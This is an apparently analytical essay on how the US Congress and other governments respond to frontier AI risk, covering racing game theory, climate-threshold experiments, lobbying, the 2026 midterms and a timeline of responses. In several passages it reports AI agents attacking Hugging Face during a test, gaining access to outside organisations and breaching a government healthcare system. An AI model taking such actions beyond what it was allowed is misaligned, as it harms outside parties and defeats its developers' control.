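*What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post, used one AI model to collect statements by each member of Congress and another to score them. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members, and only about 20 seemed to take AGI seriously. About seven of the 21 members the post names talk about AGI mainly as a race that America must not lose to China. They understand that the technology could be powerful but have not drawn the conclusion that safety campaigners expect. The scores are noisy, and a commenter who works in politics warns that a member can express concern and still vote against every bill.

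Congressional aides draft much of what their bosses vote on, but the available polling gives little evidence of how they view the risk. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules, but an aide could want that while holding almost any view about AI.

### Whether briefings change minds

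Good evidence on this is scarce, and the closest comes from research on voters. The political scientists Broockman and Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes only slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations. Officials might shift more, because many have no firm view of AI to defend, or less, because they can lose allies by changing position.

A House hearing in June 2025 shows why anecdotes are hard to interpret. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, members of the committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked a witness about automated AI research and loss of control. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had frightened many of his colleagues, and said that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. But the members had chosen to attend, and nobody had recorded their views beforehand. That same week,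 Congress seemed ready to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate later rejected the plan.

Fifteen months later, after Coxon's warning, technology policy adviser Sam Silverman said that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. This is one adviser's impression, but if it is even roughly right, the earlier hearing had reached few people beyond those who attended.

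In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks, and dozens of legislators from both parties promoted new proposals. Many of the proposals came before the briefing, so it can't have caused those. The legislators had also just seen a warning go viral and learned of the Hugging Face attack, and elections were two months away. Any of these could have led them to act, whether or not they understood the technology better than before.

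### Telling ignorance from incentive

Many people in the IST survey already think the risk is high but say the government has no process for acting on a sign that control is slipping, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for them. Asked for the biggest gaps in defences against AI threats, 59% named slow response and 48% named legal frameworks. Shanahan and Reiner consider this gap between judgement and action the most important finding. Inattention is a more plausible explanation for the 151 members of Congress without a substantial statement on AI, though some may also be staying silent to avoid offending anyone.

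The IST survey asked the same people how high they thought the risk was and how they would balance speed against safety, so its data could help show whether beliefs about the risk affect that choice. If nearly all of those with the highest estimates favoured safety, beliefs would seem to matter a good deal. If many of them favoured speed anyway, for instance because they feared falling behind China, more information about the risk would probably change little.

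A randomised trial of briefings would provide better evidence. Organisers could invite a random half of congressional offices in one month and the rest three months later. Between the two rounds, they would ask both groups the same confidential questions about facts and probabilities, then compare which bills each group sponsored. If the briefed offices understood more and acted differently, in both parties and regardless of their ties to AI companies, ignorance would be the main obstacle. If they understood more but acted as before, the cause would have to be their incentives or the procedures that limit what they can do.

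## Why those who understand the risk may still not act

At a House subcommittee meeting on AI in April 2026, the Democrat Maxwell Frost worried that the technology would outpace lawmakers, and said he had no faith that Congress would put common-sense safeguards in place. The Republican Eric Burlison asked the panel of experts what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms, the Associated Press reported. Members can campaign on a new factory or data centre in their district more easily than on safer AI, which benefits everyone a little but no district in particular.

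### A race that leaves both players worse off

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, offers a simple model of the problem. Two players, either developers or states, each choose to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table shows these invented numbers from one player's side, along with two variations.

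| One player's choice | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (all versions) | 3 | 0 |
| Race, original game | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth only 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Race, with an enforced penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

In the original game, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when both players know that the race is bad for them.

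Now suppose both players come to believe that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a developer in a hurry might lose control of its own system. Each player now does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Which one results depends on how much each player trusts the other to hold back. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above one half.

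Both players also need to hold the new belief for the outcome of this game to change. If a briefing convinced Washington but not Beijing, for example, Beijing would still race whatever Washington did, and Washington would then do best to race too.

Enforcement works even when players don't believe in the danger or trust each other. In the original game, a penalty of 2 for racing makes restraint the better choice whatever the other player does, even for a player who thinks the danger is imaginary. But the penalty racers expect must average more than 1, so a penalty of 2 works only if they think they will be caught more than half the time.

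When rival developers are in the same country, its government could impose such a penalty on all of them. Wiblin even claims that the companies are "begging to be given this time". If so, they would hold back if their rivals had to. Rival states have no government above them that could impose a penalty.

The game omits a good deal, including that real rivals meet repeatedly, so the threat of a renewed race can keep a truce alive. A player who breaks a truce here gains 1 at once but loses 2 in every later round, so a truce can hold if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. That condition is easy to meet unless one side expects a win to end the contest for good. The game also ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to a player who held back, whose payoff is simply 0. If any racing, whether by one player or both, lowers both payoffs by the same amount, and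 that amount is more than 1, holding back becomes the best reply to a player who holds back, and the outcome again depends on trust. Racing is still the better reply to a player who races, however large the loss, because the loss happens either way.

States aren't single players either. The US government cites competition with China as a reason not to slow down AI development, yet it was willing to let companies sell AI chips to Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped.

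### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A shared danger can make cooperation easier if everyone knows where it begins. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of a large country that is confident that enough others will cut their emissions to keep the world below a dangerous level of warming. The country has a selfish reason to cut its own emissions, because its cuts help prevent a disaster that would hurt it too. This is a coordination game, like the version above in which the outcome depends on trust.

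The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how well such cooperation survives uncertainty. In their 2012 experiment, uncertainty about how much damage a catastrophe would do made no difference, but uncertainty about the point that triggers it made cooperation collapse. In a 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they measured how much uncertainty about that point it takes to cause the collapse.

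In one experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student received €20 to keep in reserve and €11 to spend on up to 20 chips, ten of them at 10 cents and ten at €1. Each chip contributed paid every player in the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and announced how much they would each give, but neither was binding. In one version they knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while in the others they knew only that it was equally likely to be any value within a given range.

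| Threshold (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the three wider ranges, the best-performing group reduced its risk by 7%.

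Cooperation breaks down abruptly because an extra chip becomes worth less to its buyer than it costs. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns 5 cents, for a net cost of 95 cents. When the range is ten chips wide, an extra chip inside it cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. When the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth €7.50 to the group but only 75 cents to the buyer, who pays for it alone. Barrett and Dannenberg had calculated beforehand that cooperation should break down at a width of 15.8 chips (15 divided by 0.95), and the results fit.

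Better science could therefore help, but it might have to be very good. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested the effect of a warning halfway through a game. Groups of six had ten rounds to pay into a common fund, and players lost 90% of their remaining money if the fund fell short of a threshold. Among groups who knew the threshold was $120, 90% reached it. Among those who knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30% collected $120. This share rose to 40% when a mid-game announcement narrowed the range to $84–156, and to 70% when the announcement narrowed it to $108–132.

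Each version had ten groups, so even the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance, but the narrow warning clearly increased how much people paid in. Only two of the ten groups that received it reached $132, the total that would make a group completely safe, at $22 per person.

AI is a harder case than any of these. The students knew the range of possible thresholds and the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, an earlier experiment, found that cooperation suffered most when players did not know even the probabilities. There is no agreed range for the capability at which AI becomes uncontrollable, and there may be no single threshold. A student who kept a chip also gained only a euro, whereas a country that keeps developing AI could gain a lead over its rivals. But governments, unlike the students, can negotiate for years and punish one another. Barrett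 and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, countries need penalties such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this research to the documents in which developers set out which capabilities will trigger stronger safeguards. These documents focus almost entirely on preventing disasters and contain hardly any plans for responding together if prevention fails. Mengesha explains this by the same split between private cost and shared benefit, since the company that slows down or pays for standby staff bears the cost while everyone gains. Vague triggers are also convenient, because precise ones would limit managers' options when a competitor pulls ahead. Anthropic has noted that a developer's required safeguards can be lowered if another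 developer passes a capability threshold without them, which follows the rule in the game above that the best reply to a racer is to race.

Mengesha's summary of the experiments is wrong to include uncertainty about the *consequences* among the things that make cooperation collapse. In the 2012 experiment, cooperation survived it. If that result carries over to AI, rivals could cooperate while disagreeing about how bad a catastrophe would be, as long as they roughly agreed on where the danger begins.

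The proposed remedy is a registry in which developers, cloud providers and public agencies file plans for what they would do in given scenarios. Mengesha thinks this transparency may substantially improve coordination, even without legal commitment. It would help each side estimate *p*. But the students also exchanged plans, and fewer than one in five kept to them when the threshold was very uncertain. The proposal also includes a bond that companies would forfeit if they failed to act on their own triggers, which is more promising because it adds a penalty.

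### The deadlock between states

Wilkinson and colleagues explained in March 2026 why no such penalty exists internationally. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept a treaty whose inspectors would need access to confidential model weights and training processes. Without inspection, neither side could tell whether the other was complying.

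Middle powers such as Britain could press the two to cooperate, but they are afraid of losing access to the technology. The British government promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the general-purpose models on which other products are built. The EU as a whole has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness, partly because it fears an American backlash. Many poorer countries have no frontier AI of their own and put access to chips and data first. The United Nations can't overrule its members, and because it works by consensus, the least willing members tend to limit how ambitious it can be.

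This account is most convincing for limits on the most capable models, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that countries can still cooperate in narrow areas. They describe two main obstacles. China objects to a method of inspection, so a less intrusive method might meet its objection. The American obstacle is a lack of motive, which inspection technology will not supply.

### Money on both sides

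Inside each country, companies can try to change the rules they compete under. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels grew by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. In the United States, AI money has also gone into elections through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

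The best-funded network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found in federal records that it had received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's donation fits the game's prediction for a developer that will hold back only if its rivals must, though strict rules can also favour large firms.

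The Public First network spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. CNBC's narrower count, based on filings up to 20 October, was about $78.5 million for federal candidates, 74% of it spent in primaries, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

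The effect of this spending is hard to measure. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, against ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Its most famous success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Manhattan congressional primary. Bores lost by 39% to 35%, although his supporters spent $15 million and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Brockman then dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

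Influencing the people who write the rules may matter more than winning seats. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that all five members of the House Democrats' AI commission received unusually large sums from AI-linked committees, executives and investors. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, had Leading the Future's endorsement although he faced no primary challenger. But "AI-linked" covers donors on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Another member, Valerie Foushee, was among the main beneficiaries of Public First and has promised federal transparency rules. Donors also tend to choose politicians who already agree with them, so the money alone doesn't show that anyone changed position.

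Opponents of a bill need less influence than its supporters. As NDTV Profit points out, a bill has to pass both houses and escape a veto, so its supporters have to win at every stage, while a determined opponent who gains access to a few legislators can stop or weaken it.

### Committees, sixty votes and the veto

The first of these stages is a congressional committee. Several committees can claim AI because it affects trade, defence, the courts and much else. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House in January 2027, had not ruled out a special panel for AI. Lau and colleagues report that in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. They may all want a law, but each has a reason to want their own committee to write it.

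The Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a bill. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override him only with two thirds of both houses (67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes), so any 34 senators can keep a veto in place. After the midterms, Democrats hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If all of them backed a bill, they would need four Republican senators to end debate, but 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

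Wiblin, who wants strong rules, thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have led efforts to act on AI. He doubts it could get 67 unless supporters weakened it until it did little. A dispute over the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, illustrates the trade-off between strong rules and broad support. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been adding audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes.

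Congress has ways around a veto. Wiblin suggests attaching measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. In November, legislators from both parties were trying to add chip export controls to that bill. The Senate can also reject nominees for posts that deal with AI, and either house can question company staff under oath at hearings, which would reduce the information gap described earlier. Wiblin considers these steps too weak because none of them would slow the race.

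The 60-vote rule also restrains the industry. Leading the Future's allies want a single light-touch federal law to replace differing state rules, but they need 60 votes to pass it. Until one side gets those votes, the states can keep legislating.

### What voters want and what they vote on

American voters favour caution on AI by a wide margin. In a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In an earlier Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 68% wanted the government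 to regulate AI for public safety, with majorities across partisan groups.

Support looks weaker when a question specifies a drastic measure. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52% wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% wanted them to continue. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a pause might require respondents to give something up, while endorsing "careful" does not.

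Voters also have other worries. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led their priorities in Gallup's October poll (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Of the 1,057 registered voters polled, half called the economy extremely important to their vote, half said the same of healthcare, and 47% said the same of the war, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against the Republicans, although in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. People readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, so the exit poll probably overstates how many votes AI changed.

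Legislators have little reason to defy donors, a committee chair or the president over an opinion that rarely changes votes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, believes this has already changed and that members of Congress now fear voters on AI more than the industry's spending. A small shift could make a difference, as Bores would have drawn level if two in every hundred voters had switched to him from the winner. But legislators can respond to public anger about AI without addressing AI's gravest risks. In the CNBC survey, 63% said they would oppose an AI data centre within ten miles of their home, and a politician can block one without examining how developers test their models.

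## Whether warnings lead to action, as tested in 2026

Between July and September 2026, weeks before a national election, Americans learned of several AI incidents and one researcher's very public resignation. If visible danger prompts governments to act, the effect should be apparent in the months that followed. This is a mild test, though, because the best-known attack hit a platform for software developers and didn't interrupt services that ordinary people use.

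### From Hugging Face to Coxon

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. METR's later investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests, and in September it reported a fourth case.

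Another warning came from Australia. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders told colleagues in December that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system. He said the Australian prime minister had revealed the hack in September, and called it the first known case of a rogue AI system breaching a sovereign government. His wording deserves some caution because he was describing the case second-hand and wants a ban on superintelligence.

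Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported. His resignation reached voters and legislators at the same time, as a disaster does, but it isn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense because a resignation causes no damage.

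### What Washington did in 141 days

The quickest response in Congress took a week. On 23 July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. OpenAI's announcement had come only two days earlier, so they probably already had most of the text ready. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The July attack, which made the bill famous, began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied even if it had already been law.

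The strongest alarm came at a bad time for legislation. When Congress returned from recess on 14 September, the House had only four working days left before its members went home to campaign. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and called the issue a "hoax". The next day, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their regular policy lunch, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

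In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), John Kennedy, a Republican senator with his own kill switch bill, said that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress taking office. The table counts the days from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July.

| Date (2026) | Days | Response | Position in early December |
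|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 7 | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | In committee |
| Early August | About 20 | The administration introduces a security review of models before release | Voluntary |
| 9 September | 55 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal write to OpenAI about the attack, and Hawley announces an investigation | No new rule |
| 14 September | 60 | Trump rejects guardrails | He can veto any bill |
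| 23–24 September | 69–70 | Sanders and Representative Casar introduce bills to ban superintelligence | In committee |
| 29 September | 75 | Trump and six company leaders sign an accord | Voluntary |
| 3 November | 110 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | They take control in January |
| 3 November | 110 | Local voters pass more than 40 measures to restrict data centres | Restrictions on building, not on models |
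| 10 November | 117 | Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduce a bill for mandatory model reviews | In committee |
| 19 November | 126 | House members launch an AI safety caucus | It can propose laws but not pass them |
| 2 December | 139 | Sanders calls AI a national emergency in the Senate | No vote |

By early December, Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both superintelligence bills went to committees. The FRONTIER Act, the broadest bipartisan bill, had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would need 218 votes in a full House. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) presented action on AI as an aim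 of the Democrats, who will control Congress next year. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, and Sanders already plans to reintroduce his, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

The administration's measures don't fill the gap. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of 2 June that told agencies to create a way for developers to show the government their models before release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The review introduced in August seems to have resulted from this order rather than from the attack. California and New York had also passed their AI safety laws before July.

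### Was that slow?

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which people regard as a disaster that led to action. A federal AI law would match that pace if it passed by mid-December 2027. Five months without a law, two of them dominated by an election campaign, therefore don't show that the warnings failed.

The warnings changed what legislators talk about. Senate Democrats had formed a working group on AI three years earlier, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes one of them, John Hickenlooper, admitting to "a perception that we haven't done anything". There had been no major push for safeguards while Republicans led both houses, but by the second week of September, dozens of legislators were promoting proposals.

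The caucus is a modest but more durable result. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) lists three co-chairs and 26 other founding members. After a serious incident, the caucus is to bring in developers, experts and officials to brief members and staff. If that works, Congress will recognise the next danger sooner, though it won't necessarily decide what to do any sooner. Seven of the 26 members are Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) calls this notable because the White House so firmly opposes regulation. Co-chair Moran brings the number of Republicans to eight, far fewer than the House might need to override a veto.

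The government responded much faster to another AI story that autumn. On 29 October, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at one of Nvidia's major customers was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule 18 days later to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later, it added the customer and six other companies to an export blacklist. The department may already have been working on the rule. Even so, everyone understood the threat and an agency had the legal power to act on it, which are the conditions Wilkinson and colleagues look for in a crisis.

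No one in the US government has an equally clear power over a model that escapes from a developer's test. Trump disagrees and says the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, but he has not said how he would use it in such a case.

### Australia, Britain and the European Union

A government that was itself the victim should be the easiest to persuade to act. Australia's prime minister evidently took the September breach seriously enough to reveal it, so the warning had reached the top of the government. Acting on it still requires deciding on a response and carrying it out.

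In Britain, the political response consisted mostly of calls for action. The government's 7 September update on AI listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The danger seems to have grown since then. Sanders quoted the prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase could come from investigators getting better at spotting AI, but it would be hard to explain such a steep rise that way alone.

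The EU already had a binding law but was relaxing it. On 27 July, 11 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, an amendment took effect that postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. European legislators had settled the amendment before the attack, so it provides little evidence of how they react to warnings. It does show that a years-long legislative process can continue even when the news gives reasons to change course. The same amendment bans AI-generated intimate images, a harm voters already understood, from December 2026.

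### What moved the politicians

Legislators explain their new interest in different ways. The caucus's announcement cites the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't name Coxon. The omission may be partly tactful, since Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, like Cruz, had shared posts questioning Coxon's independence, and a caucus that wants Republican members has good reason to talk about hacking instead. Don Beyer, a co-chair, also mentions warnings from company leaders and researchers.

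Judging by the dates, the incidents alone do not seem to have been enough to prompt action. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, 50 days after the company had admitted its part in the attack but only one day after Coxon resigned. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times also dates the surge of concern to that week. But Congress had been away for much of those 50 days, and detailed reports on the attack had appeared only on 26 August, so some of the letters and bills would probably have come in September anyway.

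The incidents still mattered because they gave Coxon evidence for the warning. A researcher who resigned over a purely theoretical danger would have been easier to dismiss. Wiblin names the attack and the resignation together as the events that did most to build support in Congress, and may be right not to separate them.

Industry leaders cannot have started the rush of proposals, because Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace appeared three days after it, on 12 September. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the essay within hours. Their statements made the fear more respectable, but they also helped opponents of regulation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker, argued that if the companies want to slow down, they should do so themselves and don't need the government to tell them. He and Trump were planning to summon AI leaders to the White House, and two weeks later came the voluntary accord.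 The leaders' statements are easier to link to the accord than to any of the bills.

Amodei tried again on 30 November, when he asked for a legal limit on how fast AI can build itself and said Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The proposal immediately drew criticism from the industry, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*. News reports also make such announcements less precise. Common Dreams, for example, described the delay as a halt to development of the company's most advanced models.

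The election could also explain all of this. In September, members of Congress needed something to tell voters who disliked AI, and introducing a bill takes little effort. If the election were the only reason, interest should have faded after 3 November. Instead, Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill a week later, and the caucus followed nine days after that. House Democrats also elected Lieu, an author of the kill switch bill, to their fourth most senior post. Some members may have concluded from the results that AI wins votes, so it is important to know whether it did.

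### What the midterms were about

The most quoted figure comes from an NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Crowell & Moring describes the result as covering both AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe it as being about data centres. Because the figure combines the two subjects, it could include voters worried about electricity bills as well as voters worried about human extinction.

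"Crucial or major" is also a broad category. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about nine in ten of the roughly 100,000 voters surveyed by the Associated Press gave the cost of living one of those two ratings. Only about a quarter called AI crucial. The gap is clearer when voters have to name the most important issue facing the country. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

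Other evidence suggests that attitudes to AI followed party lines less than votes did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still mainly voted for Republican candidates. In a separate analysis, CBS News (2026) described the election as clearly a referendum on Trump, with inflation, tariffs and the war with Iran all counting against him.

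The ballot measures are a different kind of evidence because they concerned only data centres. Sanders says voters in 46 of 47 communities chose to halt or limit them. Even there, the reasons were mixed. Nazzaro and Frazin quote one campaigner who thinks data centres represent both the fear of losing jobs to AI and rising energy prices, and another who says the issue "defined affordability". Neither campaigner mentions an AI system escaping human control.

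AI was therefore probably a secondary cause of the Democratic victory, mostly because of its costs to households. Wiblin's guess that it ranked fourth or fifth fits these polls.

Politicians respond quickly to such costs. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres, but he still lost the election. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, exceeding the two thirds needed to override a veto. The bill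 has other provisions and still has to pass, but no bill on frontier models had come close to that level of support.

Politicians' beliefs about why people voted as they did may matter more than the voters' actual reasons. Hickenlooper told both candidates for Senate leader that Democrats have a "two-year audition" before the next presidential election, and named AI safety as one of three things they must deliver. If enough of his colleagues believe this, an election that was mostly about prices could still lead to a law about frontier AI, or to a law about electricity that lets legislators say they have dealt with AI.

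### What each camp can claim

People who expect institutions to act too late can point to the lack of legislation. METR estimated in January that its time horizon was doubling every 131 days. At that rate, it would grow about 2.1-fold in the 141 days to 4 December. Over the same period, the federal government went no further than voluntary reviews, and the best-known federal bill might not have covered the July attack. However, 141 days is a short time for any legislature, and nobody knows how much time there is to act.

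People who expect institutions to adapt can say that none of the incidents became a catastrophe, and that developers, journalists and Congress exposed and investigated them by ordinary means. Johnson's advice to handle AI as legislators have handled past technologies is close to this view. But the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor count on requires active government, and the federal measures taken in these five months did little to build it.

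The record best supports people who count on a visible disaster to prompt action, but only for the early steps. The warnings won attention, a bill followed within a week, and members of both parties formed a group to respond to the next incident. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that "the AI policy window is open, for now", which is close to Kingdon's own language. But the warnings did not produce a binding decision. The shock may well have been too small, which is the usual reply, but anyone can say that after any warning that fails, so the reply is weak unless people state beforehand how large a shock they think is enough.

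Wiblin guesses at what it would take for Congress to override a veto, and one of his examples is an attack that interrupts services ordinary people use. Sanders believes something like this may already have begun. In December he listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, but he gave no proof that AI had caused them, and Congress didn't treat them as that kind of event.

### Results in 2027 that would tell them apart

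An outage in 2027 that millions of people noticed, and that investigators could show an AI system had caused, would be a much harder test of the belief that visible disasters lead to action than the one in 2026. The belief would pass if a binding rule on frontier models took effect within a few months. Another round of letters, hearings and voluntary pledges would be strong evidence that institutions are too slow even when the danger is plain.

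If Congress passed a frontier law in a year without such a shock, and an agency began to enforce it, the case for gradual adaptation would gain most. People who believe in warning shots could still claim the law as a delayed effect of 2026, but its text would help to settle this. Rules for models that developers use only internally would be a direct response to the Hugging Face attack. If the law covered only released products, it would more likely be a continuation of the earlier agenda.

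The new law would also have to come in time. Wiblin cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. If they did so before any binding rule took effect, a law a few months later would do little good, even if Congress had passed it in record time.

Trump's veto makes the federal record hard to interpret, because it can stop a law that most legislators want. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports Sanders's hope that the president might still change his position, since he "changes his mind every day". State laws are easier to interpret because the president cannot veto them, though he has tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. If those six pass rules for frontier developers in 2027, the main obstacle in Washington was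 probably the president. If they only restrict data centres, the more basic obstacle is what voters ask for and what legislators think they can gain by providing it.

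## How long institutions take to act

Any frontier AI law that Congress passes in 2027 will need regulators, standards and deadlines before it changes what developers do. Earlier cases give some idea of how long institutions take to act. The slowest stage was sometimes recognising the danger, sometimes deciding what to do and sometimes putting the decision into practice, so the total time alone doesn't show what would speed up AI policy.

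### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-poisonous gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned in *Nature* that these gases drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The chlorine survives each reaction, so one CFC molecule can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

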